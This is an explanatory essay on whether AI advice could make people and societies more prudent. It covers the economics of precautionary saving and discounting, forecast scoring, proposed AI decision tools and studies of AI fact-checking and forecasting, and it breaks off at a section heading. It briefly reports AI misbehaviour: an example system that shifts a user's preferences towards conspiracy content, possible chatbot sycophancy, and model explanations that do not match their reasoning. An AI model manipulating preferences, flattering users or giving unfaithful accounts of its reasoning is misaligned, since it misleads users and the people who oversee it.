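# Whether AI advice could make societies more prudent

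## What the claim says and what prudence means

AI advice is guidance on a decision that a person gets from an AI system, most often a chatbot built on a large language model. The decision may be about a pension, an operation or a government ministry's flood defences. Some researchers believe that AI systems could lead to wiser private and public decisions if they help people reason step by step, weigh distant consequences and face uncertainty. Enough of those decisions, they believe, would produce a more prudent society, meaning one that gives due weight to future consequences and to unlikely but serious harms.

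*Design Sketches* (2026), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that people make worse decisions than they could. Learning takes effort, so they decide with less information than they could have. Finding out what is going on around them takes a lot of work, and under pressure they make choices that do not match their considered values. The note suggests that AI tools could in principle solve each of these problems. *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, an October 2025 talk by the head of Elicit, which has an AI tool for reading scientific literature, warns that people's ability to understand and steer the world has to grow faster than their ability to disrupt it. Both sources argue for building tools, but neither reports a trial of one.

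The claim depends on four conditions: the AI gives sound advice, people take it, they keep their own judgement, and individual gains add up to a more prudent society. Each condition needs its own test, because meeting one is weak evidence that the next will be met. A tool could produce excellent forecasts that nobody acts on. It could also advise millions of people well for years while they lose the skill to notice bad advice. In a separate essay on how AI may affect what people believe, Forethought lists that kind of dependence among the dangers, along with flawed early tools that keep people's trust and so shut out better ones. Forethought concludes that the overall effect could be good or bad. Individual gains may also fail to add up because, as Forethought concedes, people can make decisions that they fully endorse but that are bad for the world.

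Testing the links requires a standard for telling better decisions from worse ones. Economists and statisticians have worked out most of what such a standard needs.

### Expected utility and risk aversion

Economists describe a person's attitude to money with a utility function, u(c), which gives the value to her of consuming an amount c. When the amount is uncertain, she weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability p:

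EU = p₁u(c₁) + p₂u(c₂) + …

According to the theory, she should pick the option with the highest expected utility. If each extra unit of consumption is worth less to her than the one before, so that the second derivative of utility is negative (u″ < 0), she is risk-averse. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff.

Textbooks often use the natural logarithm, u(c) = ln c, as the utility function. If a person with log utility has an even chance of receiving 50 or 150, the average is 100, but her expected utility is ½ ln 50 + ½ ln 150, which equals the utility of a sure 86.6. She would therefore give up as much as 13.4 of the average to avoid the risk. Someone else might give up 5, or 30, without making a mistake, because the theory allows people to differ in how risk-averse they are. An adviser can correct her probabilities but doesn't have the same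 grounds for correcting her utility function.

### Prudence and precautionary saving

A person can dislike a risk without preparing for it. Ventura and Horioka (2025), in *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?*, trace this distinction to the economist Hayne Leland, who showed in 1968 that risk aversion alone does not make people save more when their future income becomes more variable. Marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, must also rise at an increasing rate as consumption falls, which means that the third derivative of utility is positive (u‴ > 0). Miles Kimball named this trait "prudence" in 1990 and measured its strength by −u‴/u″, just as economists already measured risk aversion by −u″/u′. Prudence produces precautionary saving, the extra saving that a person does because her future income is uncertain. Kimball's term is much narrower than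 the prudence of a society, since it describes one person's readiness to save against a risk.

For example, a woman with log utility might earn 100 now and expect 100 later. She earns no interest on savings and values later consumption as highly as present consumption. Her best plan is to save nothing, because one more unit of consumption is worth 1/100 to her in either period.

Now she learns that her later income will be either 50 or 150, with equal chance. The average is still 100. But an extra unit later is worth 1/50 in the bad case and 1/150 in the good one, or about 0.0133 on average, a third more than the 0.01 that it is worth today. She gains by moving money forward, and goes on gaining until the two values meet. If s is her saving, that happens when

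1/(100 − s) = ½ × 1/(50 + s) + ½ × 1/(150 + s)

The equation reduces to s² + 100s − 1250 = 0, so s is about 11.2. She consumes 88.8 now and either 61.2 or 161.2 later. She would save the same amount if her later income were certain to be 77.5.

Making a real risk visible has changed the right decision for her without changing her utility function or her values. This is the most attractive form of the claim about AI advice, because an adviser would have helped her just by asking how sure she was of that second 100, without having any opinion about how she ought to live. The result depends on the third derivative of her utility function. With quadratic utility, the third derivative is zero and marginal utility falls along a straight line, so its average at 50 and 150 equals its value at 100. A person with quadratic utility therefore dislikes the risk but saves nothing extra because of it.

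Many of the risks to people's income are more lopsided than this, since the chance of losing a job isn't matched by an equal chance of a windfall. If the woman's later income is 50 or 100, her best saving rises to 15.9. She would save 12.5 even if she were certain of getting the average, 75, so only the other 3.4 comes from prudence in Kimball's sense. Ventura and Horioka prove that any risk-averse consumer saves more when facing a pure risk of loss, and that prudence affects only how much more.

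They also show that the textbook link between prudence and saving no longer holds once people can trade other assets. Suppose the woman can buy claims for 0.50 each that pay 1 if the bad year comes. Her best plan is to buy 100 of them and borrow the 50 they cost. She ends up with 100 to spend in every case, and her saving is minus 50, although she is as prudent as ever and faces the same risk. In such an economy, prudence is neither necessary nor sufficient for precautionary saving. Few households can insure their own wages at a fair price, so the simple model remains a reasonable guide to them, but it would still be a mistake to infer a person's prudence from her bank balance.

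There is little doubt that the motive exists, but estimates of its size vary. Ventura and Horioka cite two studies from several decades ago, one that attributed 56 percent of American household saving to income risk and another that put the British figure above 60 percent. They also cite a survey of the field that found no consensus. If even the lower estimates are roughly right, advice that changes how people see their income risk could affect a large part of what they save.

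### Discounting and present bias

The woman in the example valued later consumption as highly as present consumption. Most people do not, and economists describe the difference with a discount rate, the rate at which a person values a reward less the later it comes. Under exponential discounting, an amount A that arrives after a delay D has the present value

V = A/(1 + r)^D

where r is the discount rate and a low r means patience. Each further day of delay takes off the same proportion, so a person's choice between two dated rewards depends only on the gap between them. Having made a plan, she keeps to it.

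Hyperbolic discounting follows a different curve:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here k sets how steeply value falls with delay. The psychiatrist George Ainslie traces the formula to experiments in which birds pecked for grain at rates inversely proportional to the delay before they got it. The drop is steep for short delays and gentle for long ones, which is enough to make people reverse their choices. If k is 0.2 per day, 10 now is worth 10 and 11 tomorrow is worth about 9.2, so a person choosing today takes the 10. If both amounts are delayed by another ten days, their values are 3.33 and 3.44, so she plans to wait for the 11. When the ten days are up, she takes the 10. The lecture slides *Time Preferences* use the same two amounts to show why no exponential discounter could behave like this.

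Present bias is extra weight on what happens now, which makes people abandon plans that they would endorse on reflection. A popular simplified model, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, keeps the exponential curve but multiplies the value of everything after the present moment by a factor β below 1. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) connects both hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting to procrastination and inconsistent plans. A high discount rate is not an error in itself, since a person may care more about having money when young than when old. Present bias is easier to criticise because the same person would have objected to the choice a week earlier.

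Measuring any of this is harder than the formulas suggest. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) points out that the usual experiment, a choice between money earlier and money later, directly measures the rate of return that someone requires on money. Inferring how she values consumption over time takes further assumptions. Someone who owes money at 20 percent interest has good reason to want cash now, however patient she is otherwise.

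### Calibration and the Brier score

In the savings example, the adviser was right about the chances. If the adviser had been wrong, the same reasoning would have produced the wrong answer, so good advice depends on accurate probabilities. Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events happen. Elicit explains that when a language model gives events a 70 percent chance, seven in ten of them should happen.

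Calibration can coexist with near-total ignorance. Imagine a long list of events of which half will occur. A forecaster who answers "50 percent" every time has perfect calibration and has told her client nothing. The Brier score picks up the difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities p and the outcomes o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

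Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. One who answers 90 percent for half the list and 10 percent for the other half, and is right nine times in ten, is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09. The measure also rewards honesty, since a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Kanwal and Tran recommend the measure for assessing errors in people's beliefs about the future.

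A good average Brier score over hundreds of ordinary questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can judge the risk of unlikely but serious harms. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance each year, a forecaster who gives 1 percent will average 0.0099 over the years, and one who gives zero will average 0.0100. The scores are almost identical, but a person who believes the forecast of zero will buy no insurance.

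For some decisions, nobody can supply a probability. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes problems in which no one can list the possible outcomes, the situation lies far outside past experience, or the choice will change what the chooser cares about. People who handle such problems well instead recognise what they do not know, imagine several ways events could unfold, and balance short-term interests against long-term ones. In one of the paper's examples, a political consultant imagines that his candidate has already lost and asks what could have caused it. This is plainly prudent, although he does not calculate expected utility.

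*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) warns that an AI's score or recommendation can make deep uncertainty about who people will become look like ordinary uncertainty. A model can rank a family's options using the available data, but the ranking doesn't show who its members will become as a result of their choice, and a number that looks certain may stop them from asking.

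### Why prudence has an optimum

Being more cautious does not always make a person more prudent. The woman with log utility who faces 50 or 150 does best by saving 11.2, and every unit beyond that makes her worse off in expectation. If she saves more than about 22.7, she does worse than if she had saved nothing. Suppose an over-anxious adviser wrongly tells her that her later income will be 10 or 190. If she believes this, she will save about 31, which leaves her worse off in expectation than if she had saved nothing.

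Insurance works the same way. Take a person with log utility and wealth of 10,000 who faces a 5 percent risk of losing 200. Her average loss is 10, and removing the risk is worth about 10.10 to her. If a shop sells her a warranty against that loss for 40, she ends up being too cautious. A government can also wait too long. If it delays a sea wall for another year of study, it accepts another year's risk of flooding, so the study has to be valuable enough to justify that risk.

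Whether people become more cautious is therefore a poor test of AI advice. Some people save too little and some too much, so advice that pushed both groups in the same direction would help one and harm the other. Good advice for a frightened person would often be to spend.

### Correcting beliefs and changing preferences

An adviser could also have led the woman to save 11.2 by praising thrift or making her dread poverty until her utility function changed. Her bank balance would be the same, but the adviser would have changed what she wanted instead of correcting a mistake about the facts. It is possible to test which of the two happened.

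Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, built such a test for lessons on compound interest. They asked people how much an investment was worth to them when it was described in the usual way, for instance as a sum that grows at 2 percent a day, compounded, for 36 days. They also asked the same people to value the final payment when its amount and date were stated plainly, without telling them that the two offers were equivalent. Anyone who understands compound interest should give the same answer both times, however patient or impatient she is, so the gap between the two answers measures her misunderstanding separately from her preferences.

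The lesson, which followed a popular investing book, came in two versions. Both made people value interest-bearing assets more highly and improved their scores on a financial literacy test, but only the version with practice questions and individual feedback improved the average quality of their decisions. The version without practice raised valuations regardless of whether they had been too low. Some people who had underestimated compound growth ended up valuing the assets too highly, and those who had overestimated it moved further from the correct value.

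The researchers then tested parts of the lesson separately. A version with little besides the rhetoric, including a remark about the power of compound interest attributed to Einstein, changed behaviour about as much as the full lesson but barely affected test scores. A version that kept the substance and dropped the rhetoric improved test scores but left behaviour largely unchanged. If success had been measured by higher valuations, the rhetoric alone would have counted as effective. The stakes in these experiments were small, but the results are a serious warning against judging AI advice by whether its users save more.

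Correcting a mistaken belief can make a decision worse if that mistake was offsetting another one. Ambuehl and colleagues mention that people who overestimate the calories in their food may eat more once they see accurate labels. By the same logic, a saver who overestimates her risk of losing her job but also suffers from present bias may be saving about the right amount. If advice corrects only her estimate of the risk, she will save too little.

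Even so, the case for AI advice is stronger when the advice corrects factual errors, because those can be checked. Anyone can compare a forecast of next year's income with the income that arrives. There is no such check when advice changes what people want, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows with a small example. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but exposure to them would make him want to. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. A system that maximises his total satisfaction, judging each step by the standards he holds at the time, will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two steps, and the new Bob will approve. The paper compares eight definitions of what an AI system should aim for when it can influence what people want.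 Each one either tends towards this objectionable kind of influence or is so risk-averse that it recommends doing nothing in many settings.

Kanwal and Tran respond by treating beliefs and preferences separately. In their model, the system must not increase the expected error in the factual beliefs that shape a person's preferences, and it may reduce that error where the evidence is reliable. For preferences, the model compares what the person comes to want with what she would have come to want under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The difference between the two, added up over time, must stay below a fixed limit, and a second limit restricts how far her preferences can shift at any one step. The model is a sketch, and a system could only guess at these quantities from what people say and do. But it gives a workable meaning to the idea that some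 influence is acceptable and some is too much. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes permissible preference change from manipulation.

The boundary is blurry because what people want depends on what they believe. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that students' educational preferences changed after someone corrected their mistaken folk theories about learning, and few would object to that. Wording can also affect preferences. People view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although both figures carry the same information. An adviser has to use one description or the other, but it can avoid pressuring people. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* proposes that an AI system should point out an important ethical consideration that the user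 has missed and then leave her free to weigh it.

Present bias is the hardest case because no one has to be wrong about any fact. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant can remind her of the earlier instruction and her reasons for it, but whether it then places the order depends on how much weight it gives to the future. That weight can change with the prompt. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that a future-oriented prompt was enough to make some models choose the later reward.

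## How AI tools could bring uncertainty and the long term into a decision

If a prompt can make an AI model patient or impatient, its designers need a way to learn how much weight the user would give the future on reflection. Forethought has published rough designs for tools that attempt this. Each addresses a weakness that Forethought sees in human decisions, such as missing information or choices made under pressure.

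Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that companies will build most valuable AI applications soon after they become possible, but that the market has gaps, and outside effort could bring some neglected tools forward by many months or even years. While AI is advancing quickly, a few months could decide whether a tool for foreseeing a danger arrives before the danger does. The paper suggests collecting datasets of identified errors, which developers could use to build assistants that help people avoid big mistakes. Forethought thinks that perhaps 30 percent of the people who work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, should already focus on such applications. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) compares humanity's present course to landing on an unknown planet and opening the airlock without checking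 for air, which the crew would survive only by luck.

### A mortgage through a briefing tool

"Deep briefing" is Forethought's name for an AI system that prepares a decision as an expert chief of staff would. Suppose a nurse wants to buy a flat for 300,000. She has 60,000 in savings, and she plans to put all of it into the flat and borrow 240,000 at a fixed 5 percent over 25 years. (The numbers are only an illustration, but the steps follow Forethought's design.)

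The system first asks her what she is deciding and what matters to her, reads any emails and accounts she lets it see, and does some preliminary research. It finds that she takes home 4,000 a month, spends 1,800 on everything except housing, and would receive 1,500 a month in benefits if she lost her job.

Then it searches for what happened to buyers in similar positions and works out who else has a stake in the sale, such as an estate agent who earns a commission only if she buys. It also generates options and looks for the weak point in each. Her monthly payment would be 1,403, which she can easily afford on her salary. Without her salary, she would be 1,703 short every month and have no savings left. So the system adds an option she had not considered, which is to put in 45,000, borrow 255,000 at the same rate and keep 15,000 in cash. Her payment would rise to 1,491, but the cash would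 carry her through just over eight months without work.

An AI tool can bring the long term into a decision by repeating the analysis over several time spans. For example, a person with a 5 percent chance of losing her job each year has about a 23 percent chance of losing it within five years, and the yearly figure is easier to ignore.

In the end, she sees a short brief with the best options and the trade-offs between them. The brief labels each point with the system's confidence, which is high for the monthly payments and lower for her risk of losing her job. She can open any part for more detail or change an assumption and run the analysis again. If she assumes that finding new work would take a year, the cash she needs rises from 15,000 to about 22,000. When a missing fact would be hard to get, the brief lists getting it as a separate option, such as waiting a month to hear whether the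 hospital will renew her contract.

Forethought expects two problems. First, much of what matters in a decision is hard to put into words and may not appear in any email. The nurse may half expect to stop working to look after her father, and the system will miss this unless it asks the right question. Second, models are better at standard advice for standard situations than at cases that depend on their details. The brief also depends on the 5 percent estimate. The extra 15,000 of borrowing costs her up to 750 a year in interest, less whatever the cash earns, and that might be poor value if her job were ten times safer than the system estimates.

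Koon (2025), a physician, proposes in *Developing "Full Stack" Augmented Human Intelligence* that such a tool supply relevant information and ways of reasoning, and leave the conclusion to the person. He models it on a personal finance consultant who helps a client think about values and goals she might not have considered, works out what they imply for taxes and investments, and comes back with the results so that she can adjust her plans. The nurse would have more work to do with Koon's version, but she would be less likely to accept an option just because it was at the top.

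### Questions beforehand, warnings at the last moment

The nurse can't learn from a brief whether she wants to spend ten years in that town. To help with questions like this, Forethought proposes "reflection scaffolding", an AI coach that works from her journals, voice notes, calendar and, if she agrees, video that shows her emotional reactions. The coach builds a psychological map of her, stored encrypted on her device, and they agree on what sort of help she wants. She does most of the talking, and the coach occasionally repeats something she said, asks a question or disagrees. This is meant to help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want. The coach might suggest an experiment, such as living for three months on what she would have left after paying the mortgage, and check in with her at the end. If it detects a mental health crisis, it refers her to an expert.

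Many people already use ordinary chatbots in roughly this way, and Forethought thinks a moderately useful version would be fairly easy to build. It is less sure that the people with the most to gain would use one, because they may hold fixed beliefs that keep them from starting. It worries especially about important decision-makers in governments and AI companies.

A "guardian angel" runs in the background with access to the user's recent keystrokes, messages, documents, calendar and earlier commitments. Some of its detectors check for common pitfalls, such as legal, financial or privacy mistakes, and others check for signs that the user is tired or rushed. Depending on how serious the problem seems, it does nothing or shows a small visual cue, a gentle question or an explicit warning. It can also alert someone the user trusts, if the user has opted in. Suppose the nurse told it last week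 that a lawyer would read the contract, and now she is about to sign at midnight without that review. She would see a short summary of the risk and a button to postpone, but she could still sign. Forethought calls similar tools that constrain or manipulate people "fallen angels".

Such a system could easily give too many false warnings to be tolerable. Suppose it checks 200 of the nurse's actions a week and she would regret one of them. A detector that catches 90 percent of her mistakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else will give her about eleven warnings a week, ten of them false. For even half the warnings to be right, it would have to wrongly flag less than 0.5 percent of her other actions. Forethought accepts that people will not tolerate a guardian angel until it is highly reliable. It suggests starting with narrower products, such as an email plug-in that flags an angry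 message and proposes a cooling-off period, or a check on expensive trades at a finance firm.

Someone also has to pay for these tools. Forethought discusses this problem for social media, where platforms earn their money from advertising and so choose content that keeps people on the site. A platform may resist add-ons that steer its users towards content they would still be glad, weeks later, to have seen. The owner of an advertising-funded coach would have a similar incentive, because it would earn more from a long conversation than from a good decision. Forethought does not think these incentives rule the tools out, since people should prefer the better product on reflection. But the tools are meant for people who often do not act on their considered preferences, and choosing the tools would require them to do so. Firms that want to avoid costly mistakes look like more dependable first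 customers, and Forethought suggests those in finance, law and healthcare.

### Scenarios on demand

Forethought proposes "scenario planning on tap" for decisions that depend on how other people will react over many years. Suppose a town council must decide whether to raise its sea wall now or in ten years. It would describe the situation and its plan in ordinary language. The system would help the council settle the details and treat any that remain unsettled, such as how fast the sea will rise, as variables to explore. It would then identify the main actors, perhaps the insurers, the residents and the finance ministry, and simulate events step by step. At each step, AI models would decide what each actor does, like players in a role-playing game, and a "game master" system would determine what happens as a result. After hundreds of runs, the council would get the likelihoods of the main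 outcomes and the turning points that led to them, and it could ask what would happen under a different plan.

Nobody can check a scenario for 2036 until then, so Forethought suggests testing the method on past events, using models whose training data end before the outcome, and comparing the near-term parts of scenarios with expert forecasts. It admits that a system could pass these tests and still produce coherent stories that miss how the world works. More runs will not correct a bias in the game master, such as a built-in assumption that the ministry always pays for flood damage, because the same bias will affect all 300 runs.

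Simulations can miss unlikely but serious harms. Even a perfectly realistic simulator has a 37 percent chance of never producing a 1-in-100 disaster in 100 runs, and about a 5 percent chance in 300. Forethought would like the system to search deliberately for improbable, high-impact scenarios. That would show the council the disaster, but how often it appeared would no longer reflect how likely it was.

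A reader of Forethought's newsletter with experience in scenario planning objected that the main benefit often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future, rather than from the output. One suggestion in reply was that good tools should lead organisations to do much more scenario planning, but another comment was that organisations short of time and money might use the hours they saved for something else. This doubt is reasonable, because a council that receives a finished analysis may learn more about its sea wall without getting better at thinking about the next one.

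Better foresight also helps people with bad aims. A developer could use the same simulator to work out how to protect his own land by sending the water next door, and he might fully endorse that decision. Forethought admits that its strategic tools could help people scheme at others' expense. If results keep improving with more computing power, the tools could also let the rich outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought thinks distributing the tools widely would make them more likely to do good, but it calls its overall optimism a judgement call worth revisiting.

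### Committing to save before the money arrives

Forecasts and scenarios do little for someone who already knows what she should do but keeps putting it off. Save More Tomorrow, a scheme that the behavioural economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described in 2004, addresses this problem. A worker discusses her retirement goals with an adviser and commits a share of her future pay rises to a retirement account. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) propose that algorithms could deliver this scheme.

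The delay makes the scheme suit people with present bias. Suppose a worker multiplies the value of everything after the present moment by 0.7. Saving some money would reduce her enjoyment by 100 now and increase it by 120 later. Today the later gain feels like 84, so she refuses. If the saving starts with her next pay rise, the loss is also in the future and feels like 70, which is less than 84, so she agrees. When the rise comes, she may again be tempted not to save, but the money goes into the account unless she stops it.

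In the first trial, 286 of the 315 employees approached wanted the adviser's help. Of those who met him, 28 percent raised their saving at once, 56 percent chose to begin at their next pay rise and 16 percent did not raise it. The adviser's software usually recommended saving the most that the plan allowed. He had noticed that the average worker who heard such a figure "shuts down and does nothing", so he first asked each person how much more they were willing to save. If the answer was 5 percent or less, he capped the recommended increase at 5 percent. An algorithm that copied only the software would have left out the part of his advice that got people to act.

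Ludwig and colleagues expect algorithms to improve on the human adviser in other ways. An algorithm could watch every bill and loan offer, answer questions at any hour, fill in forms and predict a person's risk of losing her job or falling ill. It could also simplify confusing documents. In New York City, 47 percent of people who received a court summons for a low-level offence failed to appear, and a clearer form reduced that share by 7 percentage points. Ludwig and colleagues gave the old form to a language model, which produced a much simpler explanation in seconds. They did the same with two credit card offers, and argue that firms would find it harder to confuse an algorithm than a person. This protection would be weaker if the firm that issued the card also supplied the adviser.

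Their larger argument is about what counts as help. They write D(X) for the decision that a person makes in circumstances X, and D\*(X) for the one she would make if she had all the information available at the time and had thought it through carefully. The difference is her error:

ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X)

People who oppose all interference assume that ε is zero or close to it. A government that enrols every worker in a pension by default assumes that ε has the same sign for everyone, or at least most people, meaning that they save too little. Yet someone who is about to be evicted may need to save less. Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms that bring each person closer to her own D\*, which they call "reflective equilibrium", a term from the philosopher John Rawls.

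Nobody observes D\*. Ludwig and colleagues suggest giving a small random sample of users other suggestions and framings after they have decided. If the users keep their choices, that is some evidence that they have reached reflective equilibrium. The test is useful, but a stubborn person would pass it, and so would someone whom the adviser had firmly convinced to make a mistake. Ambuehl and colleagues' test with two descriptions of the same investment gives stronger evidence, but few decisions come with such a pair. Past behaviour is not a reliable guide to D\* either, because an algorithm that learns to predict people's choices may also learn their mistakes and amplify them, as Ludwig and colleagues point out.

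A commitment that a worker can cancel does little damage if it turns out to be wrong. Forethought is more worried about AI tools that let states or other powerful groups bind themselves. Such groups could make credible threats to extort others, or humanity could lock in important choices before it is wise enough to make them.

### Wisdom as choosing the right method

All these tools need to detect when their method does not fit the problem. Johnson and colleagues put this ability at the centre of wisdom. In their account, people have many strategies for handling a problem directly, including rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold and formal calculations, and these strategies often conflict. The nurse may have heard that she should always keep six months' expenses in cash, and also that she should buy as soon as she can. Johnson and colleagues hold that wisdom is largely metacognition,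 by which they mean managing these strategies. A wise person checks whether she has the information a strategy needs, decides which strategy to follow when two disagree, and notices when the result makes no sense.

For an AI system, this would mean stopping at set points to assess its own confidence. If confidence fell below a threshold, the system would work through the problem again or seek outside verification. It could also keep a reliability score for each source and lower it when that source led to errors, or have independent AI systems debate a conclusion before the user saw it. In the mortgage case, such a system might tell the nurse that it can calculate her payments but has no good basis for predicting flat prices in fifteen years.

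Such habits are hard to train because developers usually reward a model for its output, and an output can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. Johnson and colleagues suggest asking the model for both its strategy and its answer, and rewarding it only when both are right. But they cite evidence that models' explanations do not always match the reasoning that produced their answers, so this training might teach a model to describe wise strategies without using them. To test for wisdom, they would give models new and detailed dilemmas and have experts score the reasoning. They think no such test can replace real-world experience, so they want developers to introduce these systems slowly.

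Johnson and colleagues mention a bias towards inaction, under which a system holds back if an action would be harmful by any of several conflicting human norms. Followed rigidly, this strategy would prevent the sea wall from being built, since almost any wall harms somebody's view or beach. They say the system would need metacognition to regulate this strategy as well. They also hope that wise machines would care about the common good, as people who reason wisely tend to, though they present this as speculation. Such concern would partly address the worry about selfish decisions that people endorse.

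### What people have built and tested

The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* aimed to turn ideas like these into working tools. It ran for twelve weeks from July to October 2025 and paid fellows between $25,000 and $50,000 to write roadmaps, build prototypes and present them to possible funders. One result was *Deep Future*, an AI agent for scenario planning. Given a news story about rare-earth minerals, it produces possible scenarios, the forces behind them, early warning signals and points of leverage. Its developer says it does several days' strategic analysis in 15 minutes. Saving that time is valuable, but it doesn't show that the scenarios are good or that people make better decisions after reading them.

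In replies to readers of Forethought's newsletter, one of the people involved said that several projects from the 2025 fellowship were continuing, several of them with the foundation's support, and that further fellowships were uncertain. Another source of funding was the *Request for proposals AI for forecasting and sound reasoning*, which offered grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting up to two years.

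Most of Forethought's designs have not yet been trialled. The best field evidence is for what its overview calls "community notes for everything", which would attach helpful context to misleading content. The social network X already has such notes, and it shows one publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher, and this advantage shrank towards both political extremes, more steeply on the right. X publicly showed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human notes, but the AI notes usually appeared later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters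 who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes again scored higher. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) adds that most of the AI notes that raters approved were on posts for which no human had proposed a note. Both studies measured whether raters found the notes helpful, and neither measured whether readers made wiser choices.

The Future of Life Foundation also helped to fund an experiment that comes closer to testing reflection itself. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In these polls, randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss policies in small groups. The researchers assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six AI models, either about policies from earlier polls or, in the control group, about travel. Across 65 policy proposals,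 average opinion tended to shift in the same direction after the policy conversations as it had after the polls. The travel conversations showed no such pattern.

Unlike the polls, the AI conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The overall spread of opinion rose slightly after the conversations, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be part of the reason, since a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

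## Whether AI gives people better probabilities

Tools like the nurse's briefing and the council's scenarios depend on the probabilities that go into them. On ordinary questions about the next few months, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones. That doesn't mean that people who consult an AI will end up with better probabilities, or that they will act differently if they do.

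### When a better probability is worth something

A homeowner can pay 10,000 for a flood barrier that will last ten years. Without it, a flood would cost her 200,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the barrier always works, that there will be at most one flood in the ten years, and that she cares only about her average loss. If p is the probability of a flood, the barrier is worth buying when

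p × 200,000 > 10,000

which means when p is above 5 percent.

Suppose she thinks the risk is 2 percent and does not buy the barrier. If the true risk is 8 percent, her average loss is 16,000, so an adviser who persuades her to buy the barrier for 10,000 saves her 6,000 on average. If she believed 20 percent and the adviser corrected that to 30, she would gain nothing, because she was going to buy the barrier anyway. If she believed 9 percent and the adviser corrected that to a true 1 percent, she would save 8,000 on average, because she would no longer spend 10,000 to avoid an average loss of 2,000.

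The Brier score ranks these corrections differently. On average, a wrong forecast scores worse than the true probability by the square of the gap between them. Moving from 2 percent to a true 8 percent improves the expected score by 0.0036, and moving from 20 percent to a true 30 percent improves it by 0.01. The useless correction improves the score almost three times as much as the one that saves her 6,000.

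The level of risk above which she should buy the barrier also depends on her attitude to risk. If she has log utility and 500,000 in wealth, that threshold is about 4 percent. An adviser needs to know roughly where her threshold lies to tell which errors are worth correcting.

### How an AI forecaster works

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater built to answer yes-or-no questions about the future. For example, someone might ask it whether the river will flood the homeowner's house within ten years.

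The system starts several agents, each a language model that can search the news. Each agent works independently, choosing its own search terms, reading the results and deciding what to look up next. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) describes a similar system, from the company Cassi AI, that also breaks the main question into sub-questions. For the house, these might be how often the river has flooded before and who maintains the embankment upstream.

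AI models forecast measurably better when they search well. In Alur and colleagues' tests, a model that could not search had a Brier score of 0.123, and one that directed its own searches scored 0.114 (lower is better). When the researchers fixed the search procedure in advance and used the weaker of two search services, the model did barely better than with no search.

Each agent then gives a probability. A single agent is unreliable, because it may miss an important fact or start from the wrong base rate (how often similar events happened in the past). If five agents put the flood risk at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 23 percent, their median of 3 percent is below the homeowner's threshold for buying the barrier, but their average of 7 percent is above it, so her decision depends on how the estimates are combined.

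Alur and colleagues found that a simple average was hard to beat. When they asked a language model to read all the forecasts and settle on a final number, it gave outliers too much weight and did worse than the average. They got better results from a "supervisor" agent that looks for the reasons behind a disagreement and runs further searches to resolve it. In this case, it might discover that the fifth agent had read about a crack in the embankment. The other four agents are probably closer to the truth if the council has since repaired the crack, but otherwise they have missed an important fact.

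Averaging forecasts works best when forecasters make different mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can improve a group more than a stronger one that duplicates what the group already has.

The last step is statistical recalibration. Alur and colleagues report that language models hedge, so that an event with a true probability of 85 percent might get a forecast of 60. They correct this with a method called Platt scaling, which adjusts the logarithm of the odds:

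ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

Here p is the original forecast and p′ is the corrected one. The designers fit a and b to past results. When a is above 1 and b is zero, every forecast moves away from 50 percent. With a = 2, for example, a forecast of 60 percent becomes 69 percent.

The same correction turns 8 percent into about 0.75 percent, and the homeowner does not buy the barrier. Her decision is right if the model exaggerates small risks as much as it hedges near the middle. If it doesn't, the correction costs her 6,000, even though it improves the average score. Designers of advice on unlikely harms should therefore check the correction separately at low probabilities, where they have the fewest events to test it on.

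### How accurate AI forecasts are in late 2026

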